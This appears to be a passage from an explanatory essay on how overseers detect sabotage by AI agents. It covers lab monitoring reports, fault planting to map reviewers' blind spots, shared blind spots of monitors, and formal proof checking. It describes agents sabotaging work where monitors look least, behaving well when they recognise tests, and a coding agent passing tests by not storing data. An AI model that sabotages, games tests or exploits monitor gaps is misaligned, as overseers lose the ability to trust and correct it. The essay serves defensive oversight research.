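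Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its August report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted copy for its spring review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Even the public version of the August report, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes an instance of unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources and were unmonitored, so the monitor's flags could not show what they did.

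UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

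Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the model's system card.

In November 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce announced another outside check, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning and will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

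### How much does "not observed" prove?

A clean result is only as informative as the assessment's chance of noticing a problem. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model sabotages some of its work at 10 percent. If the model does so, the assessment notices with probability s, and for simplicity it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of sabotage is

0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9).

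Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model exploits gaps in oversight, and testing finds no sign of it. If the tests had a 90 percent chance of catching such a model, the probability falls to 1.1 percent, which is reassuring. If they had a 50 percent chance, it falls to 5.3 percent, and if they had a 10 percent chance, only to 9.1 percent. METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods is in effect doubt about how likely the tests were to catch such a model.

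Repeating the assessment helps if each attempt has an independent chance of detecting sabotage. If ten such assessments each had a 50% chance, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand times. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes all ten, they will all come out clean for the same reason. Evaluation awareness is therefore a problem even when it improves behaviour, because many clean tests can then provide little more evidence than one.

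Monitoring real work avoids some of this trouble, and it can put a limit on how common sabotage is. If a monitor finds nothing in n randomly chosen jobs, and it would catch a share d of any sabotage, an overseer can be 95 percent confident that the share of jobs with sabotage is below about

3 / (n × d).

In the earlier example, the overseer caught 89 percent of faults in the report on average, but 35 percent of those in the appendix. After 30,000 clean jobs, an overseer using the average would conclude that fewer than one job in 8,900 contains sabotage. If a saboteur always used the appendix, the correct limit would be one in 3,500. Both limits are tolerable. But where the overseer catches only 1 percent of faults, the limit is one job in 100, and where it catches none, the clean record sets no limit.

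Developers rarely know how likely they are to detect sabotage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that checks agents' reasoning and actions, warns that monitoring can miss issues and flag legitimate activity. UK AISI says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

The clean record still has some value. Anthropic's searches found a false tip that the police site had treated as spam, so they can detect quite minor misbehaviour when it reaches the outside world. A program can search millions of transcripts for web requests, but a wrong value in a settings file looks normal until someone works out what it should have been.

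## How can overseers find and close their own blind spots?

Overseers can find out where they tend to miss faults by planting known ones in different places and counting how many they catch. Estimating a 90 percent detection rate to within five points takes about 140 planted faults per place. Planting also helps reviewers catch rare faults, but mainly ones that resemble the planted faults, and it can cause many more false alarms. Most other remedies shift attention from one place to another without increasing the total, and a second reader helps little if both readers overlook the same things.

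### Fictional bombs in real bags

Many airports test their screeners during ordinary work with software called threat image projection. The software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to 1–4 percent of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. These fake threats are planted test items, which are known faults that overseers insert to measure whether reviewers catch them.

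The share of test threats that a screener catches is an estimate of that screener's detection rate. The European Union prescribes extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the score, so it should reflect skill more than luck. Luck affects the score because the software picks each threat and its place in the bag at random, and some combinations are much easier to spot than others.

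Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance from chance)

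Luck affects a screener's score less as the screener sees more planted threats. The number of threats needed for a reliability of r is proportional to r/(1 − r), so a reliability of 0.9 requires almost four times as many as 0.7. In the first half-year, 93 threats per screener were enough for 0.7, which is acceptable as a first indication, and 357 were needed for 0.9, which is ideal when a score has consequences for someone. By the last half-year, these numbers had roughly doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728 threats.

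The numbers rose because the screeners' scores did. Once the average passed 90 percent, the screeners differed too little for the test to rank them well. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the fictional threats, since the airport replaced as few as 10 percent of those threats a year. So reliability can be low even when the software measures detection well. If all screeners were equally good, reliability would be zero, however precisely the airport knew their shared detection rate.

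The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. For each standard deviation that a screener scored above average on the planted threats, the odds of catching the real item were nearly 50 percent higher. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones. An airport can use planted threats to tell good screeners from poor ones, but a screener who catches 90 percent of them may catch a smaller share of real bombs.

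The airport's data had no usable count of false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water. A screener might therefore score highly partly by being quick to stop bags. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only through the software may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no fictional threat. An engineer could likewise assume a suspicious line of code is safe after learning that it was not planted as a test.

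### When a planted item looks planted

A planted item measures detection only if reviewers can't recognize it as planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that 34 percent of projected images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or one that stood at an angle while everything else in the tray lay flat. The problem affected 8 percent of the images of bags and 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays.

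*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much this helped screeners by showing 600 of the projected images, along with many harmless images, to 83 screeners. Threats at an odd angle were easier to detect, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated with a model that screeners would have missed the oddly angled threats 6.5 percentage points more often if the angle had looked natural. These threats made up about a sixth of the images, so correcting their angles would have raised the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

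This distortion is small but uneven. Odd angles were about four times as common among loose items as in bags, so the software overstated the screeners' performance more in some places than in others. The researchers suggest projecting threats onto moderately full bags, where they blend in better. This would make each item more realistic, but the airport would learn less about how well its screeners check trays.

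### Planting faults in code and agents' logs

The same method can measure a scrutiny profile. The overseer makes several copies of a real code change and inserts the same kind of fault in a different place in each. The fault might be near the top of the first file in one copy, in a settings file in another, and in test data in a third. Each reviewer sees at most one copy of any change, mixed in with unaltered changes that show how often the reviewer raises a false alarm. The share of faults caught at place x is an estimate of d(x). The review tool must restore the clean version before anyone can merge the change, much as the airport software shows the bag again without the bomb.

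Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on two AI monitors, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex. According to Apollo's own report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), staff inserted failures of varying severity into real trajectories and measured what the monitors missed. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

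Realistic test items are harder to make for an agent's log than for a suitcase, because a harmful step has to fit with everything before and after it. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers planted known violations while changing the agents' tasks as little as possible, and made up to three versions of each violation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 500 artificial transcripts written by one model and revised until another judged them realistic. This process also records where the misbehaviour occurs in each transcript, which a scrutiny profile requires.

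But a transcript that looks real to a language model may still differ from real sabotage in ways that affect whether a monitor catches it. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1 percent to 23 percent, depending on how they produced the planted transcripts. Sanayei and colleagues' system caught 97 percent of planted faults but did much worse on agents' real errors.

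Planted faults are better for comparing how well an overseer catches faults in different places than for predicting how much real sabotage the overseer would catch. If the same fault is equally artificial everywhere, its artificiality shifts all the detection rates in a similar way, so a place with a much lower rate is probably a real weak spot. Planting can't reveal a weakness to a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

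### How many planted faults does a profile need?

Suppose the true detection rate at one place is d, and the overseer plants n faults there. The measured rate will be within e of the true one about 95 percent of the time if

n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) / e²

For a detection rate of 90 percent and a margin of five points, that is

n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 138.

Places where the overseer catches fewer faults need more planted faults, because chance affects the measured catch rate most when catches and misses are about equally common. A place with a 35 percent catch rate needs 350 planted faults, and one with a 50 percent catch rate needs 384. Profiling ten places, each with a catch rate of about 90 percent, would take nearly 1,400 planted faults for each kind of fault.

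Measuring an AI monitor this way is feasible because it can read thousands of test logs without delaying any real work. Measuring people is much slower. If an engineer reviews 50 changes a month and 3 percent of them contain a planted fault, the engineer sees three planted faults every two months. At that rate, measuring how well one engineer catches faults in one place would take almost eight years. A group of 100 engineers would see enough planted faults in a month, but the result would be the group's average, so a weakness that only some of them have could go unnoticed.

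An overseer needs far fewer planted faults to find a weak spot than to measure it precisely. In the earlier example, the overseer caught 95 percent of faults in each of nine chapters but only 35 percent in the appendix. With 20 planted faults in each of the ten parts, the overseer would catch about 19 in each chapter and 7 in the appendix. The margin of error for the appendix would be about 21 percentage points either way, but the gap between it and the chapters is much too large to be chance. The overseer could therefore find the problem with 200 planted faults and use the remaining effort to fix it.

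The overseer also has to decide what counts as a place. If the ten parts were files, and reviewers read the top of each file carefully and skimmed the rest, averaging the results by file would hide the pattern. Each planted fault should be labelled by, for example, its file, its depth in that file and the type of content, so that the overseer can group the same results in different ways.

### Does planting also improve detection?

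Planted faults make faults less rare, so they might reduce the low-prevalence effect. The threshold model used earlier for X-ray images, with the same numbers for suspicion, suggests that they could help a lot. If one change in 10,000 contains sabotage, the threshold with the fewest errors is so strict that the reviewer misses 94 percent of the sabotage. If the overseer plants similar faults in 3 percent of the changes, the reviewer misses only 37 percent, but also raises about 39 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless changes, up from almost none.

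In this model, planting makes the reviewer readier to object but no better at telling sabotage from harmless work. Research on visual search mostly supports the idea that rarity changes the threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, in which people searched for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. When targets were rare, the threshold was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but people's ability to distinguish targets from harmless items did not change reliably. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

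*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, describes four experiments on whether planted targets can counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a target in 10 percent of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback to a block of 250 raised the share of the original targets that the students found. Either half or all of the added displays contained a target. It made no clear difference whether they came all at once or were spread through the block.

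The next experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to other targets. Another 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied the proportion of each letter among the planted targets. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more the students improved at finding it. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students became no better at finding the other.

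A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, suggested why. Planted targets raised the detection rate from 68 to 76 percent, although people looked at about the same number of items before answering that there was no target. They had begun looking first at items that resembled the more common planted target. Similarly, an engineer who keeps finding planted faults in invoice formulas may learn to look harder at those formulas. Some faults therefore have to be planted in settings files if they are to help against sabotage there.

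False alarms stayed at about 2 percent or lower in all four experiments, so the only apparent drawback of planting was the time it took. But people who look carefully rarely mistake an L for a T, so these experiments provide little evidence about the drawbacks of planting when harmless items look suspicious.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a harder task and compared planting targets with spending the same time on a second person's check. In one condition, two people looked at every image and a third settled disagreements, as at a breast screening service in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person looked at each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

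When the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours, the planted images probably led people to find more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent. People were no better at telling targets from the background than under double reading. A version with letters gave weak evidence of a real improvement. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

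Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, mostly students. The rules for confirming a target also differed. If only one reader had marked an image, a single reviewer decided under double reading, but with planted images a second reviewer could still confirm a target the first had rejected. The second review alone would raise both hits and false alarms.

Competent sabotage is probably more like a blurred disc than a T, so an overseer should expect planting to cause false alarms. The time lost to them depends on how closely harmless code resembles sabotage. If each false alarm takes half an hour to resolve, the 39 per 10,000 changes in the threshold model would take about 20 hours. At a false alarm rate of 20 percent, resolving them would take 1,000 hours for the same number of changes, and reviewers might start to dismiss their own suspicions.

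### What to tell reviewers afterwards

The two 2026 studies seem to have conflicting results on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold became even stricter when people learned after every display whether they had been right. In the January study's fourth experiment, the group given feedback found 75 percent of the targets, compared with 68 percent for the group without it.

The difference is probably due to what the feedback covered. When targets are rare and people get feedback on every display, nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing. The group in the January study received feedback only on planted targets, so every message reminded them that targets exist. An overseer should therefore tell engineers which planted faults they caught or missed, but not congratulate them on every clean change they approved.

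The case for feedback is weaker than it looks from those two percentages. The lead of the group that received feedback was not reliably larger in the block with planted targets than in the block without them, where nobody got feedback, so the groups may have differed regardless of feedback. Planting targets also worked without feedback, at least for the target that people saw often.

### Changing how reviewers read

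In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, developers found a discount fault 61 percent of the time when it was in the first file and 36 percent when it was in the last. If the review tool swapped these two files for half of the reviewers, the chance of catching the fault would be about 48 percent in either file. Shuffling the files this way doesn't raise the average, but it prevents a saboteur from choosing the position where reviewers are more likely to miss the fault.

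Shuffling works better with two reviewers. If both read from top to bottom and miss faults independently, at least one of them catches a fault in the first file 85 percent of the time, but a fault in the last file only 59 percent of the time. If one of them starts from the bottom instead, the figure is 75 percent for both files. This improves the worst case by 16 percentage points and the average by about 3, without any extra reading.

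Shuffling makes the work harder to understand, though. An alphabetical list keeps files from the same folder together, while a shuffled one scatters them. A reviewer who sees a function used before seeing what it does may miss a fault they would have noticed in a better order. Shuffling an agent's log would be worse, since the result of a command makes little sense before the command. An overseer could keep the log in order and have different monitors start at different points, but a monitor that starts partway through would have to judge the first steps it reads without knowing what came before.

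Splitting a long file into short segments weakens the effect of position, and Sovrano and colleagues found more flaws that way, but someone reading one segment at a time can't see a fault that spans two. If each segment shares half its lines with the next, any two lines up to half a segment apart appear together at least once, though the overseer reads everything about twice. The mix-up of cents and euros in the billing software involves files 2,000 lines apart, so with this overlap, the segments would need to be 4,000 lines long to guarantee that a reader sees both files together, and the whole change is only that long.

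There is also little evidence that splitting helps people find rare targets. The January study cites an experiment in which showing half of a display at a time did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. The effect also persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. These results suggest that making reviewers spend more time won't be enough.

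A checklist instead helps reviewers who could recognize a fault but aren't looking for it. But it draws their attention to the listed items and away from everything else. Xu's monitors caught nearly every leak in the detail they had to compare and almost none in a passing remark. Similarly, the students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Different reviewers could use different lists, so that no item is left off all of them.

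Another option is to change the question. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that the January study describes, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, and people often picked the actual target. But they also picked an item in every display that had no target. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

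Asking an engineer for the most suspicious line in every change would create the same problem. If one change in 10,000 contains sabotage, at least 9,999 of every 10,000 lines the engineer names will be harmless, and whoever judges them will still be looking for something just as rare. Asking is still useful if the overseer can test a single line thoroughly in a way that would be impractical for the whole change.

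### Why a second reader may add little

How much a second overseer helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same faults. If each catches 89 percent of faults, and the second is no more likely than usual to miss a fault that the first has missed, together they should miss only 0.11 × 0.11, or about 1 percent.

Suppose both readers have the profile from the earlier example, including its 65 percent miss rate in the appendix. Even if their misses are independent within each part, a saboteur who puts a fault in the appendix gets it past both of them 42 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Over the whole report, they both miss 4.5 percent of randomly placed faults, almost four times as many as the simple calculation predicts.

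The second reader could instead be a data specialist who catches 95 percent of the faults in the appendix but only 35 percent of those in each chapter.

| Readers | Faults caught in a chapter | In the appendix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general reader | 95% | 35% | 89% |
| Two general readers | 99.8% | 58% | 96% |
| One general reader and one specialist | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Working alone, the specialist would catch 41 percent on average, less than half the general reader's rate. The specialist is still the better second reader, even for honest mistakes, and the advantage is much larger against a saboteur. An overseer who hired the two readers with the best individual scores would therefore choose the wrong pair.

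These figures still depend on the two readers' misses being independent within each part. If both readers miss a fault because it looks exactly like ordinary data, the second reader adds nothing. People's misses seem to overlap. Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a person was more likely to miss a rare target if their partner had missed it. According to the January study, some experiments found that double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect and others found that it doesn't.

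The blind spots of two AI monitors may overlap even more, especially if the monitors are copies of one model or learned from similar text. Pistillo and colleagues also note that a monitor may share blind spots with the agent it oversees. The agent could then guess where the monitor is weak simply by considering what it would overlook itself.

Overseers can plant faults to measure how much two monitors' blind spots overlap. Suppose each monitor misses 40 of 200 planted faults. If their misses were independent, they would have about 8 in common. If they have 30 in common, the pair catches 85 percent of the faults, hardly better than the 80 percent one monitor catches alone, and the money for the second would be better spent on a different kind of monitor. The comparison is meaningful only if neither monitor sees the other's verdict.

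The overseer must also decide what to do when the two readers disagree. The overseer will catch the most faults by acting whenever either reader objects, but if each reader raises false alarms on 5 percent of harmless reports, the pair may raise them on nearly 10 percent. If the overseer acts only when both object, there will be almost no false alarms, but two general readers would catch only 12 percent of faults in the appendix. As a compromise, a third person can settle disagreements, but this works only if that person doesn't have the same weakness.

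### What developers could publish

People outside an AI company can't plant faults in its internal work, so they depend on what the company reports. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and after further filtering by AI, people review about 50, at most one transcript in a million. OpenAI's reports imply that people review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding trajectories.

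These shares are tiny, but reading even 1 percent of Anthropic's transcripts would mean at least 500,000 a week, more than any team of people could read carefully. A low share is acceptable if the monitors reliably pick out the right 50, but the share doesn't show whether they do. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They point out that American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories, for instance, must analyse test samples whose correct results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

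Testing the whole process matters because each stage can lose some of the flaws the previous one passed on. Suppose a company's monitors flag 95 percent of planted flaws, later filters keep 60 percent of those, and people recognize 80 percent of what reaches them. The company then catches about 46 percent of the flaws, though it could truthfully advertise a 95 percent detection rate. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees had noticed independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only obvious cases.

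GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of work they monitor for each type of use, the share of planted attacks that reach human reviewers, and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. It also asks for the delay between an attack and its detection, since this kind of monitoring happens after the agent has acted. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of flags could make delays much longer. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years, although a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

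Publishing a detection rate also gives companies a reason to plant easy faults. GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make artificial attacks resemble real ones, but outsiders can't tell from a percentage whether they do. Independent assessors could choose the faults or keep part of the test set secret from the company. Even then, Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how often real attacks are detected, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

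Both proposals ask for overall rates, but an average would hide a weak spot. Publishing the full scrutiny profile would reveal it, but would also show future models where it is, since they learn from public text. A company could instead publish its average and lowest detection rates without saying where the lowest occurs, and show the full profile only to an outside assessor. Readers would then know how large the worst gap is, though a model would still have to work out where to find it.

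## Which checks do not depend on a reader's attention?

Planting faults, shuffling files and adding readers all still rely on somebody reading well. A program that applies the same rules to every line checks them all equally carefully. In November 2026, such programs confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was 17 million lines long. People still had to read the statement, about twenty lines, to check that the proof proved the right thing. Most of the work that AI models do can't be specified so exactly. For that work, overseers have partial substitutes for proof checking, each of which catches one kind of harm anywhere in the work but misses other kinds completely.

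### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Alpöge had found with Claude. Someone reading at the billing engineer's pace of a line a second would need 590 eight-hour days to read the proof.

The proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, accepting a step only if it follows from earlier results by a fixed rule. Suppose a proof has established that no even number above 2 is prime, and that 10 is an even number above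 2. The kernel accepts "so 10 is not prime" and rejects "so 9 is not prime", which is true but doesn't follow from those results.

A proof checker rejects a proof if any step is invalid. If the checker's kernel works, the probability of detecting a gap in the logic, d(x), is therefore 1, whether the gap is in line 9 or line 9 million.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same output file, and several checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running an independently written kernel without errors on the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. On 25 November, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version that proves the same statements in about 76,000 lines, which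 is still 19 times as long as the change to the billing software.

### What people still have to read

The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code looks right, but it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone had limited the theorem to n = 4 by mistake, the kernel would accept a proof, since Fermat proved that case.

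The statement proved in Lean is sometimes weaker than the paper's claim. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

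The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was more reliable. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it entered Mathlib, Lean's main library, well before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. Experts had vetted it, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. The release also proves a generalized version, for which it supplies its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines each of these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes real exceptions, so changing "less than" to "at most" would have made the statement false.

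A short statement can also depend on long definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. If a definition in that code is wrong, the Lean statement could differ from the actual conjecture.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, even those buried deep in the files, and Rubinstein's list contained only Lean's three standard ones.

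The checking program may itself be faulty. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel had accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a slightly outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

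A developer can prove that a program has certain properties, whereas a blind spot shared by two human readers is hard to fix. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The developers also made a version in another programming language because the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. People still have to trust the underlying set theory and the official kernel that checked the consistency proof.

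Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug to avoid the work of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to.

Compiling a Lean file runs code, so a file could also do damage even if every proof step in it is valid. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author put the proof in a sandbox before trying to compile it, in case the code deleted files. The attempt ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only on a much larger machine that Anthropic provided. The final checks of the Riemann proof ran on an exported copy that can't execute anything.

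Finally, mathematicians mostly read the written paper, which the kernel doesn't check. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. The theorem still holds, but a false step in the written proof could go undetected. Claude Fable 5.2's descriptions of its code had the same weakness, because they were the part that people read and nothing ensured that they matched what the code did.

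### Errors that experts had missed

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the proof, which dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff had produced in 24 days. It has 43.1 million lines, or about 2,900 for each page of the original proof.

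Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

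The false assertion had stood for 40 years in one of the most important proofs of the twentieth century. Its readers were experts with every reason to care, but a reader can trust a colleague's result and move on, whereas the kernel accepts nothing that rests on an unproved step. These errors were honest, but the kernel would also have rejected a deliberate one, because its checks don't depend on how natural a step looks.

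The check is weaker for definitions. The statement that Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them describing the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. In November, Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is the proof itself, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list and the statement would be false.

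### Software with proofs

The same method works for programs. The theorem is then that a program always meets its specification, which is an exact description of how it should behave. For the billing software, the specification might include "every payment goes to the account named in the customer's contract". A proof of that would rule out the misdirected payments in the opening example, whichever of the 4,000 lines might have caused them.

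Such proofs used to be too expensive for almost all software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library. The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed through years of automated testing. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly runs open-source programs on generated inputs to find crashes.

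In November, Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the proof has more than three million lines. *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (AI Founders, 2026), a less direct source, gives a higher total and adds that people wrote 26,000 lines. It also notes that the proof covers only certain properties, so it doesn't show that Signal as a whole is secure.

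Both projects dealt with compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. This avoids a problem that Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn about in *The proof is in the spec*, which is that an agent may write a simplified model of a program in Lean and prove things about the model while the real program stays faulty. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 pull requests with fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct.

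### Work that has no complete specification

Even ordinary software is hard to specify in full. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a standard sample website entirely in Lean. It concludes that the site could be "partly" correct by construction. Two sets of tests define what the site must do, and the proofs cover only a few properties.

Exact specifications are harder to write outside software. If a company asks a model which of its research projects to stop, a good answer depends on what the projects would have discovered, which nobody can write down in advance. Good advice depends on what the person wants, and people often find that out only when they see the options. In data analysis, the arithmetic has an exact specification, but the decision to leave out customers who cancelled in their first week does not, because it may be sensible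 for one question and misleading for another.

An overseer could list conditions that good advice must meet, such as citing real sources and staying within the budget. Even a partial list is useful, because each condition excludes one kind of harm everywhere. But the list doesn't protect against harms that nobody included, so a saboteur could satisfy every condition and still recommend the worst project.

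### Tests, re-runs, builds and access limits

Automated tests run a program and compare the results with the expected ones. They catch any fault that changes a tested result, whether it is in the first file or the sixtieth. But they check only selected inputs, unlike a proof of correctness, which covers all of them. If a fault misdirects the payments of one customer in 100,000, a thousand tests with randomly chosen customers have about a 1 percent chance of including that customer.

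Tests also miss requirements that nobody thought to test. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by not storing the data, and still passed the tests. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass no matter what its code does, so it must not be able to edit them. AI Founders draws the same lesson about proof checkers from the Signal project.

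Re-running an analysis can catch altered figures in places that readers skip, such as the appendix of data tables in the earlier example, where the overseer caught 35 percent of faults. A second party runs the original code on the original data, and a program compares every number in the appendix with the new output. This check misses errors in the code itself, because the same code will produce the same wrong figures. A second analyst who writes new code and starts from the raw data can catch those errors, but two competent analysts may disagree for good reasons, so someone has to judge the differences. Neither method helps if the raw data are false.

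A reproducible build lets anyone check whether finished software matches its source code. Everyone who compiles the same source should get a file that is identical to the last bit. If the file a company ships differs from the one others get, something changed between the source and the product. Part of the XZ backdoor was in the release packages but not in the project's public source code, and a build from the public source can expose that kind of mismatch. The check cannot detect harmful code in the source itself, because everyone who compiles it gets the same harmful file.

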